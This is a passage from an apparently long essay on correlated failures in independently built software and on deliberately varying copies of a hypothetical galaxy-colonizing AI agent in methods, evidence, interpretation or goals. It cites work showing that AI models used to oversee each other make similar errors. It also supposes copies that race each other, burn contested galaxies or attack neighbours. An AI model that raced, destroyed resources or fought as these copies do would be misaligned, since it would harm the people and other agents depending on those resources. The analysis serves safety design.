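The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not when a computer rounds its numbers. To check whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer tested only whether the angle at one of them was zero. They forgot that the angle is 180 degrees if that point is in the middle. One of these programs failed on 231 inputs because of this. Another failed on 37, and the first program failed on all of those too.

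All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis occurred in programs from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. Experience did not prevent them either, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other students' programs.

### The dispute and the later experiments

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped propose N-version programming, and his former students. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) quotes and answers their objections. The critics called the programming process casual and thought 200 acceptance tests far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' own published experiments. In one of those experiments, the average program failed 27 per cent of its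 tests, although Knight and Leveson conceded that the tests may have been unusually difficult.

The critics also pointed to a later experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which six teams worked in six programming languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that this count does not test independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They added that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed the algorithms in detail, so the six programs had little room to differ.

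This reply is convincing, partly because one of the critics took part in a NASA study of 20 programs that also rejected independence. But *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) gives a different reason why the missile-defence program may have been an unusually hard case. Many of its conditions are true if any one set of points satisfies them, so a program that misjudges one set still gives the right answer whenever another set makes the condition true. Every program's error is hidden on those inputs, so all the errors can show at once on the remaining ones, even if they are unrelated. Bishop reports that this effect could make shared failures ten or a hundred times as frequent as they would be if the programs failed independently.

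The NASA programs, which calculated an aircraft's acceleration from its sensor readings, left little room for hiding errors in this way, but they still failed together. Many of their programmers had misunderstood the same parts of the problem.

Using different versions did help in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority vote of three failed on about 40 on average. If programs with the same failure rates had failed independently, the vote would have been wrong on about one input in a million. Voting therefore made the system about 17 times as reliable, rather than the hundreds of times that independence would have given.

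Later gains were of a similar size. Bishop reports that failures fell by a factor of about 4 for the average trio of NASA programs and about 13 for a later set of flight-control programs, or 58 if the voting system could also correct a program's errors. Results varied widely among the NASA trios. Between 60 and 80 per cent outvoted every failure, depending on how the sensors were operating, but a tenth reduced failures by 20 per cent or less.

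The most encouraging result comes from *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005). In 2002, 34 teams in Hong Kong wrote the same sensor program that NASA had used in 1985, from a corrected specification. Only four of the 34 versions failed in 100,000 tests, and pairs of them failed together 57 times. Independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 62. Yet during development, some Hong Kong teams made the same mistakes as American teams 17 years earlier, although they used a different programming language. Four of them, like 11 of the NASA teams, forgot to cut the sensor readings down to 12 bits. The acceptance tests caught these mistakes because the testers knew what to look for.

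### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that developing programs separately is not enough to make their failures independent. They assumed only that some situations are harder than others.

Imagine all the versions that teams might write from a specification, and let θ(*x*) be the proportion of them that fail in situation *x*. If the builders pick two of these versions at random, the probability that both fail in that situation is θ(*x*)². Averaged over all situations, this comes to

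P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, there would be only the first term. The second term is positive unless every situation is equally hard. This holds even if the teams never copied one another or attended the same lectures.

Suppose that nine-tenths of the situations are easy, and 1 per cent of versions fail in each of them. The other tenth are hard, and 91 per cent of versions fail. A single version then fails in 10 per cent of situations overall. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together in 1 per cent of situations. In fact they fail together in

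0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² ≈ 0.083

or 8.3 per cent.

A majority vote hardly helps here. With three versions, the majority is wrong in 9.8 per cent of situations, compared with 10 per cent for one version. Adding more versions moves the error rate back towards 10 per cent, because a large majority of them will be wrong in practically every hard situation. If ten copies of the agent, each with its own build, faced the same situation, all ten would fail in about 3.9 per cent of cases, compared with 1 in 10 billion if their failures were independent.

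These numbers are deliberately severe. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's own examples, even the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of the versions to fail, and a single version fails about twice in 10,000 inputs. Voting then works well, but getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions, whereas five would be enough if the versions failed independently. The example also shows that a low failure rate is not evidence of independence, which depends on how much the difficulty varies from one situation to another.

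### Making the methods differ

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams come from one population, so they tend to find the same things hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that use different methods. If method B makes different situations hard, its versions may succeed where those of method A fail. Suppose each method has its own hard tenth, and the two do not overlap:

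| Situations | Share | A fails | B fails | Two A versions both fail | An A and a B both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for A only | 10% | 91% | 1% | 82.8% | 0.91% |
| Hard for B only | 10% | 1% | 91% | 0.01% | 0.91% |
| Easy for both | 80% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| All situations | 100% | 10% | 10% | 8.3% | 0.19% |

A pair with one version from each method fails together in 0.19 per cent of situations, compared with the 1 per cent expected if their failures were independent. But if a tenth of A's hard situations are also hard for B, the joint failure rate rises to 1 per cent, and if a fifth are, it rises to about 1.8 per cent.

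Real programs sometimes fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Bishop describes tests on software for shutting down a nuclear reactor, in which researchers could switch individual faults on and off. Some pairs of faults almost never caused failures together, because the faulty output was always 1 in one program and always 0 in the other, so one of the two was always right. Other pairs failed together far more often than chance would predict. Nobody had planned either result, which suggests that builders would find it hard to choose methods whose weaknesses do not overlap. Using different programming languages is not enough, since Bishop found that the choice of language had little effect on how many faults the versions shared.

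Studies of language models suggest that separately developed AI systems may not differ enough either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to questions with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the missile-defence experiment with 48 programs that AI agents had written in three languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs in a million, compared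 with 115 expected by chance. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. Taking a majority vote of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The majority was never wrong in 68 per cent of the trios, but in the worst trios it was wrong 419 times.

The ten-galaxy agent could also use different builds inside each galaxy, as the Swedish railway did around Gothenburg. Before any drastic step, Copy 5 would consult two planning programs, one built with each method, and wait if they disagreed. In the example above, both planners are wrong in only 0.19 per cent of situations, but they disagree in as many as 20 per cent, so Copy 5 would often have to stop and investigate. These delays are reasonable for an agent in no hurry, as long as waiting is safe, which it isn't for a copy that must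 dodge an approaching star.

Copies built differently would also lose one advantage of being identical, because a repair Copy 2 made to its mining software might not work on the other copies' software.

### Failures too rare to test for

The builders would want to know before departure how often their ten designs would fail together. If shared failures were common, they could measure this by testing, as Knight and Leveson did. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) argues that no practical amount of testing would be enough for very rare failures.

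Suppose two versions each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any hour. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. But if the versions share an obscure fault, the true chance might be 1 in 10 million. Engineers could then run both for 100 years and would probably never see them fail together. If they took this as evidence of independence, they would believe the pair to be a thousand times as safe as it is.

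Testing each version separately would not solve this problem either. It would tell the engineers how often each one fails, but the joint failure rate could still be anything from zero up to the failure rate of the more reliable version. They could use a theory of how programmers' mistakes overlap, but they would first have to show that the theory holds for failures this rare, which would take even more testing. As Butler and Finelli point out, an experiment can therefore show that versions fail together too often, but it cannot show that highly reliable ones are independent.

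The problem is much worse because the copies have to work for billions of years. If a shared failure happens on average once in a billion years, the builders would have to run a thousand complete sets of the ten designs for a million years to expect to see it once. That delay might be acceptable, since on Ord's figures it would put only about 0.02 per cent of the reachable universe out of reach. But a test near home would miss any conditions found only in a distant galaxy. Simulations could run much faster than real time, but they would contain only the situations somebody thought to include. The tests of Ariane 5's inertial units, for example, left out the rocket's own trajectory.

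Different builds probably still help. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that using different versions makes a system more reliable than using a single version. They find no agreement about how much more, and they consider the reliability of any particular system difficult to determine. The builders of the copies in the ten galaxies could therefore reasonably expect fewer shared design flaws, but they could not reliably estimate the improvement. A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification might rule out failures that no test would ever find, but it would not show that the specification was right.

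### Ten builds of one goal

Many of the faults that survive testing come from the specification. Bishop describes an experiment with reactor software in which only 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing did. In another experiment, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs to protect a reactor. When researchers compared the finished programs, every fault they found came from something the specification had left out or stated ambiguously.

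Even a careful comparison can miss such errors, because the standard used to judge correctness may contain them too. Knight and Leveson acknowledge that they would not have noticed a fault shared by all 27 programs and the reference program. In the three-country experiment, the researchers had treated their final programs as perfect, but a later comparison revealed that these programs shared a fault, which the acceptance test had missed because the test itself was wrong.

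A shared terminal goal is a specification in this sense. Suppose the builders give ten teams the goal from the factory example, "the happiness of beings whose brains are made of nerve cells". The teams may use different languages, planning methods and theories of physics, but if all ten agents work perfectly, all ten will leave the software minds in their factories to suffer. Bishop warns that relying too heavily on different versions may produce "high conformity to the wrong specification".

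Using separate teams could still help the builders discover that a goal is vague. Most of the faults in the three-country experiment appeared in only one program, because the teams had read the same unclear passages differently. If the builders had written only "promote happiness", one team might have counted software minds and another might not. The builders would discover the disagreement when they compared the ten agents before departure, and would have to decide which team was right. But a goal that is precise and wrong would produce no disagreement, because all ten teams would understand it correctly. The agents would disagree about the factories only if at least one of them had a different goal.

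## What could be allowed to vary: methods, evidence, interpretation or values?

Controlled divergence means that builders deliberately introduce differences between copies and keep them within set limits. The most drastic form would be to give the ten agents different goals. Milder forms keep the goal the same. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep an "internal ecology" of different societies, so that the whole civilization is less likely to go bad at once. He leaves open how far the differences should go.

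| What varies | What stays the same | Flaws it can guard against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| When each copy adopts a change | Everything, once all have adopted it | New mistakes that show up during the wait | Improvements arrive late |
| Reasoning methods and construction | The goal and the evidence | Design flaws | Builders must check ten designs |
| The evidence, or its order | The goal and the design | Conclusions that depend on what a copy learned first; harmful information | Some copies know less |
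| How copies interpret the goal | The wording of the goal | Misreadings of a vague goal | Copies may come to work against one another |
| Terminal goals | The list of permitted goals and the rule for dividing galaxies | A mistaken goal, if a better one is on the list | Every goal gets fewer galaxies |

### Trying a change in one galaxy first

Copies that adopt a change at different times differ only temporarily. When many copies will have to absorb some information, *AGI and Lock-in* proposes showing it to a few of them first, testing whether their goals have changed, and only then telling the rest. Suppose Copy 1 thinks of an argument that would persuade any copy to care less about how long a pleasure lasts. As long as the other nine haven't heard it, they can compare Copy 1's choices with their own. They shouldn't rely on Copy 1's recommendation, because a copy whose goals have changed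 will want the others to change too.

A trial reveals only mistakes that appear before it ends. If a new mining program fails near a kind of star that each copy meets once in 100 million years on average, a million-year trial in one galaxy has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the fault. A trial of 300 million years has a 95 per cent chance, but the other nine galaxies must do without the program until it ends.

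A trial would not help fix a bad goal, because the other nine copies would reject the change, just as they rejected Copy 3's amendment about software minds.

### Different methods and construction

Ten different builds would probably share fewer design flaws than ten identical ones, although programs written by separate teams still fail together more often than they would by chance. The builders would also have to make sure that every build had the intended goal. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of ending up with the wrong goal, the chance that at least one galaxy went to such an agent would be about 10 per cent. The average loss would be no greater than with a single design, but builders with limited time could give each of ten designs only a tenth of the attention they could give a single one.

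Even identical copies may develop different working methods after a long separation. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that this poses no great danger, because the copies could all carry a perfectly preserved algorithm for settling such differences if they met again. However, they would then also share any mistake in that algorithm.

### Different evidence

*AGI and Lock-in* describes a test in which fresh copies see the same evidence in different orders. The same approach could also help with high-stakes decisions. Each copy would get a different summary of the situation, and the copies would then compare their judgements and advise on which summaries to give to further copies.

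Suppose the goal is "happiness, in whoever has it", and Copy 3 asks five fresh minds whether its software workers suffer. One mind reads about the workers' circuits first, and another starts with the workers' own accounts of their days. If the five split three to two, Copy 3 learns that the answer depends on how the evidence is presented, which it could not have learned from a single mind.

A panel of judges who share one mind can correct errors that vary from judge to judge, but not errors they all make. Suppose that on one question in ten, the mind's way of thinking leads it to the wrong answer whatever it reads. On the other nine, each judge has an independent 20 per cent chance of being misled by its summary. A single judge is then wrong 28 per cent of the time, and a majority of five is wrong 15 per cent of the time. Adding more judges cannot bring the error rate below 10 per cent. The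 judges should also record their verdicts before they talk, because one persuasive judge could otherwise sway the rest.

The builders could tell two of the ten copies never to read the others' discoveries. A theorem that freezes planning software could then spread to only eight galaxies. But the two isolated copies would also miss any warning about the mining software, and if the builders let warnings through, one might contain a harmful message.

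### Several interpreters of one goal

Even if the wording of the goal never changes, it will need interpreting in new cases. Suppose a copy runs the same happy mind, thought for thought, on two computers at once. The goal "promote happiness" doesn't specify whether this produces twice as much happiness as using one computer, yet the answer may determine whether a galaxy should contain a trillion different lives or a trillion runs of the best one.

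A central interpreter could put a lot of effort into getting each ruling right, while copies that each kept their own version of the goal might drift into conflict. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests using several interpreters, so that a central one doesn't become a single point of failure, and having them settle their disagreements before anyone applies a ruling more widely.

Settling disagreements makes the average ruling better, but it also brings back the risk that every galaxy makes the same mistake. Suppose there are ten interpreters, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of being right. If every galaxy follows its own interpreter, eight galaxies get the right answer on average, and the chance that all ten get it wrong is about 1 in 10 million. If the interpreters vote first, toss a coin to break ties, and bind every galaxy to the result, the average rises to 9.8, but the chance that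 all ten are wrong rises to 2 per cent. Someone who wants the most total value across galaxies should prefer the vote, but someone who mainly wants at least one galaxy to go well should not, because the vote makes total failure nearly 200,000 times as likely. Real interpreters who all came from one mind would share blind spots, so both arrangements would be riskier than in this example.

The interpreters could settle only the questions where the galaxies must act together or where a wrong answer would be a catastrophe, and let practice differ on the rest. They could also record dissenting opinions so that a later panel could reopen a case. But they could not wait to see which galaxy turned out better, because they disagree about what "better" means.

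Ten interpreters would be no help with a goal that is clear and wrong, such as the one that left out software minds.

### A portfolio of moral views

To guard against a clear but mistaken goal, the builders could send out copies with different terminal goals. Suppose they are 60 per cent confident in a pleasure view, on which a good galaxy contains as much pleasure as possible. They give 30 per cent to an achievement view, on which knowledge, friendship and difficult projects are valuable, and 10 per cent to a wilderness view, on which galaxies are best left untouched.

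They could give all ten galaxies to the pleasure view. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, call this rule "My Favourite Theory". They could instead divide the galaxies six, three and one, in proportion to their confidence in each view. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, find this intuitive for charitable giving and report that the philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who have promised to give away billions of dollars, appear to follow something like it.

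Assume for now that a galaxy is worth 1 if its copy has the right view and 0 otherwise. If value adds up across galaxies, the proportional division has an expected value of

0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6

The table compares it with other divisions. The "diminishing" column assumes that value grows with the square root of the number of good galaxies:

| Pleasure / achievement / wilderness | Additive value | Diminishing value | Chance of at least one good galaxy |
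|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 / 0 | 6.0 | 1.90 | 60% |
| 8 / 2 / 0 | 5.4 | 2.12 | 90% |
| 8 / 1 / 1 | 5.2 | 2.10 | 100% |
| 6 / 3 / 1 | 4.6 | 2.09 | 100% |

If value is additive, any division lowers expected value, because each galaxy that moves from the pleasure view to another has a smaller chance of being good. If returns diminish, dividing is slightly better. Proportional division is never the best option here, because giving eight galaxies to pleasure and one to each of the others does at least as well in every column. Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that maximizing expected value favours proportional division only by coincidence, or when returns diminish at exactly the right rate. Logarithmic value, where each doubling of a view's share adds the same amount, is one such case.

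The table also assumes that a good galaxy is worth the same on every view. Suppose instead that an untouched galaxy is worth 20 if the wilderness view is right. Its expected value is then 0.1 × 20 = 2, compared with 0.6 for a galaxy of pleasure, and someone maximizing additive value would leave all ten galaxies empty because of a view they think is probably false. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, and they disagree about whether anyone can compare stakes across moral theories.

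Newberry and Ord avoid the comparison by imagining a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to its probability. With 100 delegates, the wilderness view gets ten, however much its supporters think is at stake. The delegates bargain and then vote as though a lottery would decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This gives the majority a reason to bargain with even a small minority. The option with the most votes actually wins, which avoids the risk of a lottery choosing an option that hardly any delegate supported.

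The lottery gives the achievement delegates a 30 per cent chance of all ten galaxies. If value grows with the square root of the number of galaxies, that chance is worth 0.95, while three galaxies for certain are worth 1.73. The other delegates also do better by dividing, so a deal should be easy. If value is additive, the lottery and the division are both worth three galaxies to the achievement delegates, and nobody gains from a deal.

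### Compromises that do better than dividing

Some views can be largely satisfied with a small share of resources. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 99.99 per cent of resources to digital minds that turn resources into well-being extremely efficiently, and 0.01 per cent to humans. A utilitarian who wants the greatest total well-being would find this about 99.99 per cent as good as the ideal. By ordinary human standards, it might be over 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything, because even that tiny share would be enormous wealth. The paper therefore recommends such a split, partly as a hedge against moral error. *Stratified Utopia* suggests allocating each kind of resource to the values that place the most weight on it. On that principle, the wilderness copy should get the galaxy with the most living planets.

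One use of a galaxy can sometimes be good on two views. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. If a galaxy used this way were 80 per cent as good as the ideal on both the pleasure view and the achievement view, ten of them would have an expected additive value of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, compared with 6.0 from giving everything to pleasure. But all ten galaxies would again be alike, and all ten would be bad if the wilderness view were right. Forethought also doubts that such mixtures are common when each view implies a very specific best use of resources.

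The copies could also make deals after settling. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two colleagues who each plan to give $1,000 to charities on opposite sides of a dispute over gun control. They realize that their gifts would cancel out, and agree to give the money to Oxfam instead. Similarly, the achievement copy might spare a living planet if the wilderness copy let it build an observatory on a dead moon. Ord thinks the main practical obstacle to such trades is trust. Copies in galaxies millions of light years apart would find it even harder to trust each other.

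Dividing up the galaxies could waste much of their potential value if the owners don't make deals with each other. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy and can fill it either with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values. Suppose instead that there are ten owners, and each values their own galaxy at 1 if they fill it with simulations of themselves, values other owners' simulations at 0, and values any galaxy of the shared kind at 0.3. Each owner does better by choosing simulations, so each ends up with 1, although each would have had 3 if they had all chosen the shared kind.

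### Who writes the list?

The main objection to such a portfolio is that it still has a single author. The original agent or its builders choose which views are on the list, how much weight each gets, how to divide the galaxies and what no copy may ever do. If the pleasure view and the achievement view both ignore the welfare of software minds, nine of the ten galaxies may have factories full of suffering software minds, and the wilderness galaxy would escape this only because nobody builds anything there.

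Trade between the copies would not correct this, and might make it worse. Ord points out that a moral trade is sure to be an improvement only by the traders' own standards. Two copies could agree to expand their factories, and both would count the deal as a success. Ord thinks people's moral views probably cluster near the truth, if there is one, so trades would usually help. That is reasonable for views people reached separately, but less so for a list one agent drew up.

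Still, a list is easier to get right than a single goal, because the builders only have to include the right view, not identify it. Suppose there is a 15 per cent chance that none of the three views is right, and that otherwise the odds are 60, 30 and 10 as before. Giving everything to the pleasure view then fails completely 49 per cent of the time, while a division that includes all three views fails completely 15 per cent of the time. In that 15 per cent of cases, all the copies still share the same flaw, as they would with a single wrong goal.

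Dividing the galaxies is also less sensitive to how the builders count views. Suppose they split the pleasure view into three slightly different versions at 20 per cent each. Under My Favourite Theory, the achievement view would become the favourite at 30 per cent and all ten galaxies would go to it, even though the builders still think some version of the pleasure view is probably right. Newberry and Ord raise this objection to the theory. Under proportional division, the three versions would still get six galaxies in total, though each might require a different use of them, since the best kind of pleasure on one version could be nearly worthless on another.

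The rule for dividing could have flaws of its own. When Bostrom (2009) first described the parliament, he called it "a kind of metaphor" and "a bit under-determined". Newberry and Ord admit that specifying it fully may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. One difficulty is that majorities can go round in circles. Suppose three equally large groups of delegates rank plans A, B and C as follows:

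- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

Two-thirds of the delegates prefer plan A to plan B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If they vote on two plans at a time and drop the loser, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the winner.

This regress is not fatal, because it stops at a rule that somebody has to write. That rule needs to be easier to get right than a complete set of values. A full parliament may not be easier, but a fixed allotment of eight, one and one probably is, because little can go wrong with it except the list itself. The builders could partly guard against omissions from the list by leaving one galaxy unsettled, since nobody would suffer in factories there, whatever the list had left out. They would need another shared rule on whether anyone could ever settle it.

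### Why would an agent agree to this?

An agent that is certain of its goal still has reasons to vary its methods, its evidence and perhaps its interpreters, because variation can help it catch mistakes that would keep it from achieving that goal. Bostrom notes that a superintelligent singleton might increase its internal diversity for this kind of reason.

Varying the goal itself is different, because an agent certain of the pleasure view would have no reason to accept it. If value were additive, the agent would expect to lose a fifth of the total by dividing the galaxies eight, one and one. If value grew with the square root of the number of galaxies, it would still expect to lose about 11 per cent. An agent only 60 per cent confident in the pleasure view might agree to the division, but if it later became almost certain, it would want the other galaxies back.

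The motive could come from the builders instead. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) argues that agents with different values who are competing for power may all expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one wins everything. Suppose three factions have 60, 30 and 10 per cent chances of seizing all ten galaxies, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the galaxies. The factions can expect 4.8, 2.4 and 0.8 galaxies from fighting, and could have six, three and one by agreement. Each faction can prefer the agreement without doubting its own values. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that the factions could jointly design AI systems to embody the compromise and give them the power to enforce it, so nobody would have to rely on a rival's promise.

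The builders could also make the division hard to undo by giving each copy only one of the views as its terminal goal and leaving no central agent in charge. Goal preservation would then protect the differences between the copies, just as it would have protected a single shared goal. The wilderness copy would not adopt the pleasure view, or vice versa. The drawback is that even if the pleasure view is right, and every copy eventually learns that it is, a division of eight, one and one would produce at most eight good galaxies unless the other two changed hands.

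## Would copies that differ start racing each other again?

Ten copies with one agent-neutral goal have no reason to race each other, because none of them loses anything when another reaches a galaxy first. Copies with different goals may lose a great deal when that happens, so the differences that protect them against a shared flaw could bring back the wasteful races that a single agent avoids.

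### How a colonization race burns resources

Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) is an economic model of such a race. Small probes, which Hanson calls seeds, land at stars or other "oases", build up industry there and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first seed to land keeps it. Settlers choose how long to stay before moving on, how fast their seeds fly and how much armour the seeds carry.

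Suppose two families of settlers leave the same star along the same route. One takes 100 years per star. The other takes 99 because it puts more of each star's resources into its seeds. The slower family finds every star it reaches already owned, and after 9,900 years it is one star behind. The frontier therefore fills with the settlers who put the most resources into expanding, whatever else they might have wanted to do with the stars.

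Hanson works out how far this goes. Each colony founds, on average,

*R* / (*C* × *A*)

new colonies, where *R* is the resources it has gathered by the time it launches, *C* is the cost of a seed, and *A* is the number of seeds that must set out for one to arrive. As long as this number is above 1 at the frontier, some settlers can launch earlier or fly faster, found fewer colonies each, and still not die out. They will pull ahead of everyone else. The frontier becomes stable only when the number has fallen to 1, at which point the settlers have turned all their growth into speed.

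They will also spend enormous resources on small advantages. If a trillion ordinary seeds must leave for one to survive the journey, a million seeds with half the risk per light year would do just as well. A colony at the frontier would therefore spend up to a million times as much on each tougher seed.

Hanson compares the outcome to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Many resources would remain unused, because a project such as collecting most of a star's light takes too long to produce a benefit. But settlers who fell behind and kept their ancestors' preferences would hurry after the frontier instead of staying to make good use of what was left.

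A race between the ten copies might be milder than this. Hanson's settlers make short hops, so selection acts on them over many generations. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, points out that probes able to fly straight to distant galaxies would need only a few generations, so the pressures on them might be different. Good goals could also survive the race. A probe with instructions to build happy lives later weighs hardly more than one without them, so a happiness-maximizer could race as hard as any competitor until no empty galaxies remained within reach, and then use the resources that were left, though those it had burned on the way would be lost.

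Extra fuel also buys less and less. Sandberg assumes a civilization that can turn matter into energy perfectly. If it makes a fraction *f* of its mass into probes and burns the rest to launch them, they leave at a speed of √(1 − *f*²) times the speed of light. Ignoring cosmic expansion, a journey of a billion light years then takes:

| Mass burned per kilogram of probe | Speed (share of light speed) | Journey time |
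|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 86.6% | 1,155 million years |
| 9 kg | 99.5% | 1,005 million years |
| 99 kg | 99.995% | 1,000 million years |

Going from 9 kilograms of fuel to 99 saves only about five million years. An agent without rivals would rarely think that worthwhile, but a racer has to do it if its rival might. Collisions with dust limit how fast probes can travel, and once both sides reach that limit, neither gains by burning more fuel per probe. Sandberg suggests that launching then becomes a gamble on whose probe survives.

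### What a new race would need

A race requires four things at once, so removing any one of them would prevent it:

| Condition | What might remove it |
|---|---|
| Some resources have no owner | Dividing all the galaxies before departure, or delaying divergence until they all have owners |
| Whoever arrives first gains by it | Assigning galaxies by lot, or limiting how much anyone may own |
| The contenders want different things done with the resources | Varying the copies' methods but not their goals |
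| Nobody can enforce an agreement | An enforcer in every galaxy, or copies that can predict one another |

Bostrom says one advantage of a singleton is that it could avoid the kind of race Hanson describes. A singleton could prevent such a race by enforcing an agreement, even if its members wanted different things.

Copies can use different methods without disagreeing about goals. If Copy 3 mines with swarms of tiny machines and Copy 7 with a few huge ones, they still both want the gas cloud to go to whichever of them can support more happy lives with it. But they could start racing if each overrates its own machines. If Copy 3 thinks it could support eight billion lives and Copy 7 only six billion, Copy 3 will burn up to a quarter of the gas to get there first, and Copy 7 may reason the same way. They could run a trial to find out whose machines are better, provided they are close enough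 to compare results before the cloud is gone.

Differences in belief can be much more dangerous. In the factory example, suppose both copies have the goal "happiness, in whoever has it", but only Copy 3 has concluded that software minds can suffer. Copy 3 might then value an empty galaxy at 80 units if it takes the galaxy itself and −200 if Copy 7 does. It would rather burn the galaxy than let Copy 7 have it, even though they share a terminal goal. Exchanging evidence might resolve the disagreement, but if one exchange takes 100 million years, rival probes may reach the galaxy before the copies agree.

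Copies with different terminal goals have a reason to race that no amount of evidence removes. How hard a copy races depends on how much it values what its rival would do with the prize. If it values a galaxy in the rival's hands at a fraction *s* of what the galaxy would be worth in its own hands, it will burn up to 1 − *s* of the galaxy to be sure of winning it. Copies with the same aim have an *s* of 1 and burn nothing. If *s* is 0, a copy will burn almost the whole galaxy to keep the little that remains. If the pleasure copy and the achievement copy both planned societies that the other considered 80 per cent as good as its own ideal, neither would burn more than 20 per cent. Builders who want copies with different goals can therefore limit the waste by choosing goals that overlap.

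### Would the copies fight?

The philosopher Émile Torres argued in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018) that settling space could make humanity's destruction more likely. Each planet has its own environment, so its settlers would evolve into a new species, much as animals do on islands. In a longer article in the journal *Futures*, Torres added that these species would have their own politics and religions and would live in permanent fear of one another, as Thomas Hobbes thought people without a government would.

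Milan Ćirković, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), replied that war between stars would hardly ever be worthwhile. Defenders would have an overwhelming advantage in reconnaissance, supplies and the ability to concentrate their forces, and they could destroy much of what an invader came for. Anyone who wanted more resources could find billions of undefended stars elsewhere. In response to Torres's worry about weapons that destroy galaxies, Ćirković calculated that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take tens of millions of years and as much energy as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns would release.

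Ćirković also argues that descendants who no longer reproduce biologically would leave behind the aggression that natural selection gave us. He concedes that divergent goals and ideologies could still cause conflict, and that delays of millions of years between galaxies might have some of the effects Torres fears. Both concessions apply to copies with different goals in different galaxies. Torres's evolutionary argument applies to them much less, because error correction would keep the copies from mutating into new species.

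Ćirković has the better case about war. Sandberg similarly argues that an invader can expect to use more resources than it gains if the settlers can convert matter into energy and would rather waste their resources than surrender them. But he makes an exception for invaders who want something other than resources. A copy that believed its neighbour was running factories full of suffering minds might attack even if it expected to lose resources, because the suffering would stop even if the neighbour burned its galaxy in response.

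Peace would not prevent a race, because racers would compete for the same billions of undefended stars that make plunder pointless. Strong defences raise the stakes, since if nobody can dislodge an owner, whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it for good. Ćirković himself expects an agent that wants to build as many spaceships as possible to spread its values further than one that wants paperclips. This is close to Hanson's selection effect and requires no fighting.

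Ćirković's most serious objection is moral. He thinks Torres's argument would also justify suppressing diversity on Earth, and he blames history's worst atrocities on attempts to impose uniformity. He suggests the objection may also apply to singletons. Anyone who shares his view has a reason to let the copies differ even if that doesn't guard against flaws, and would accept some waste to allow it.

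### Dividing the galaxies in advance

The builders could assign every reachable galaxy to one of the copies before any copy leaves, but the assignment wouldn't stop a copy from taking another's galaxy. If Copy 7 reaches one of Copy 3's galaxies first and fortifies it, the defender's advantage that protects rightful owners will protect Copy 7 instead.

In Sandberg's analysis, when two groups race and can see each other's actions, the richer group wins everything, because it can send similar probes to the same places with more energy behind each. It could also respond in kind if the poorer group sent fewer but faster probes to a handful of targets. The poorer group therefore does best to launch early and secretly. If the builders gave eight galaxies to the pleasure view and one each to the achievement and wilderness views, the pleasure copies could break the agreement openly, and the copies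 with the other two views would have a motive to break it secretly.

Dividing space into large regions may also leave some pressure for speed. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a mailing-list exchange from March 1998, Hanson argued that each region's occupants would still fear falling behind their neighbours. Wei Dai asked whether that pressure would exist only at the borders, leaving the interiors almost untouched. Hanson doubted they would stay that way for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to find out. Separate galaxies make better territories than neighbouring regions of stars, because almost nothing worth taking lies between them.

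Secure borders would not keep the copies equal either. Bostrom says an agent can be outcompeted in two ways. It can lose its resources and die out, or it can keep what it has while its share of the total shrinks. If the wilderness copy leaves its galaxy untouched while its neighbours build, it will be outcompeted in the second way, which it may not mind. But Bostrom doubts that agents in this position could hold off their competitors indefinitely.

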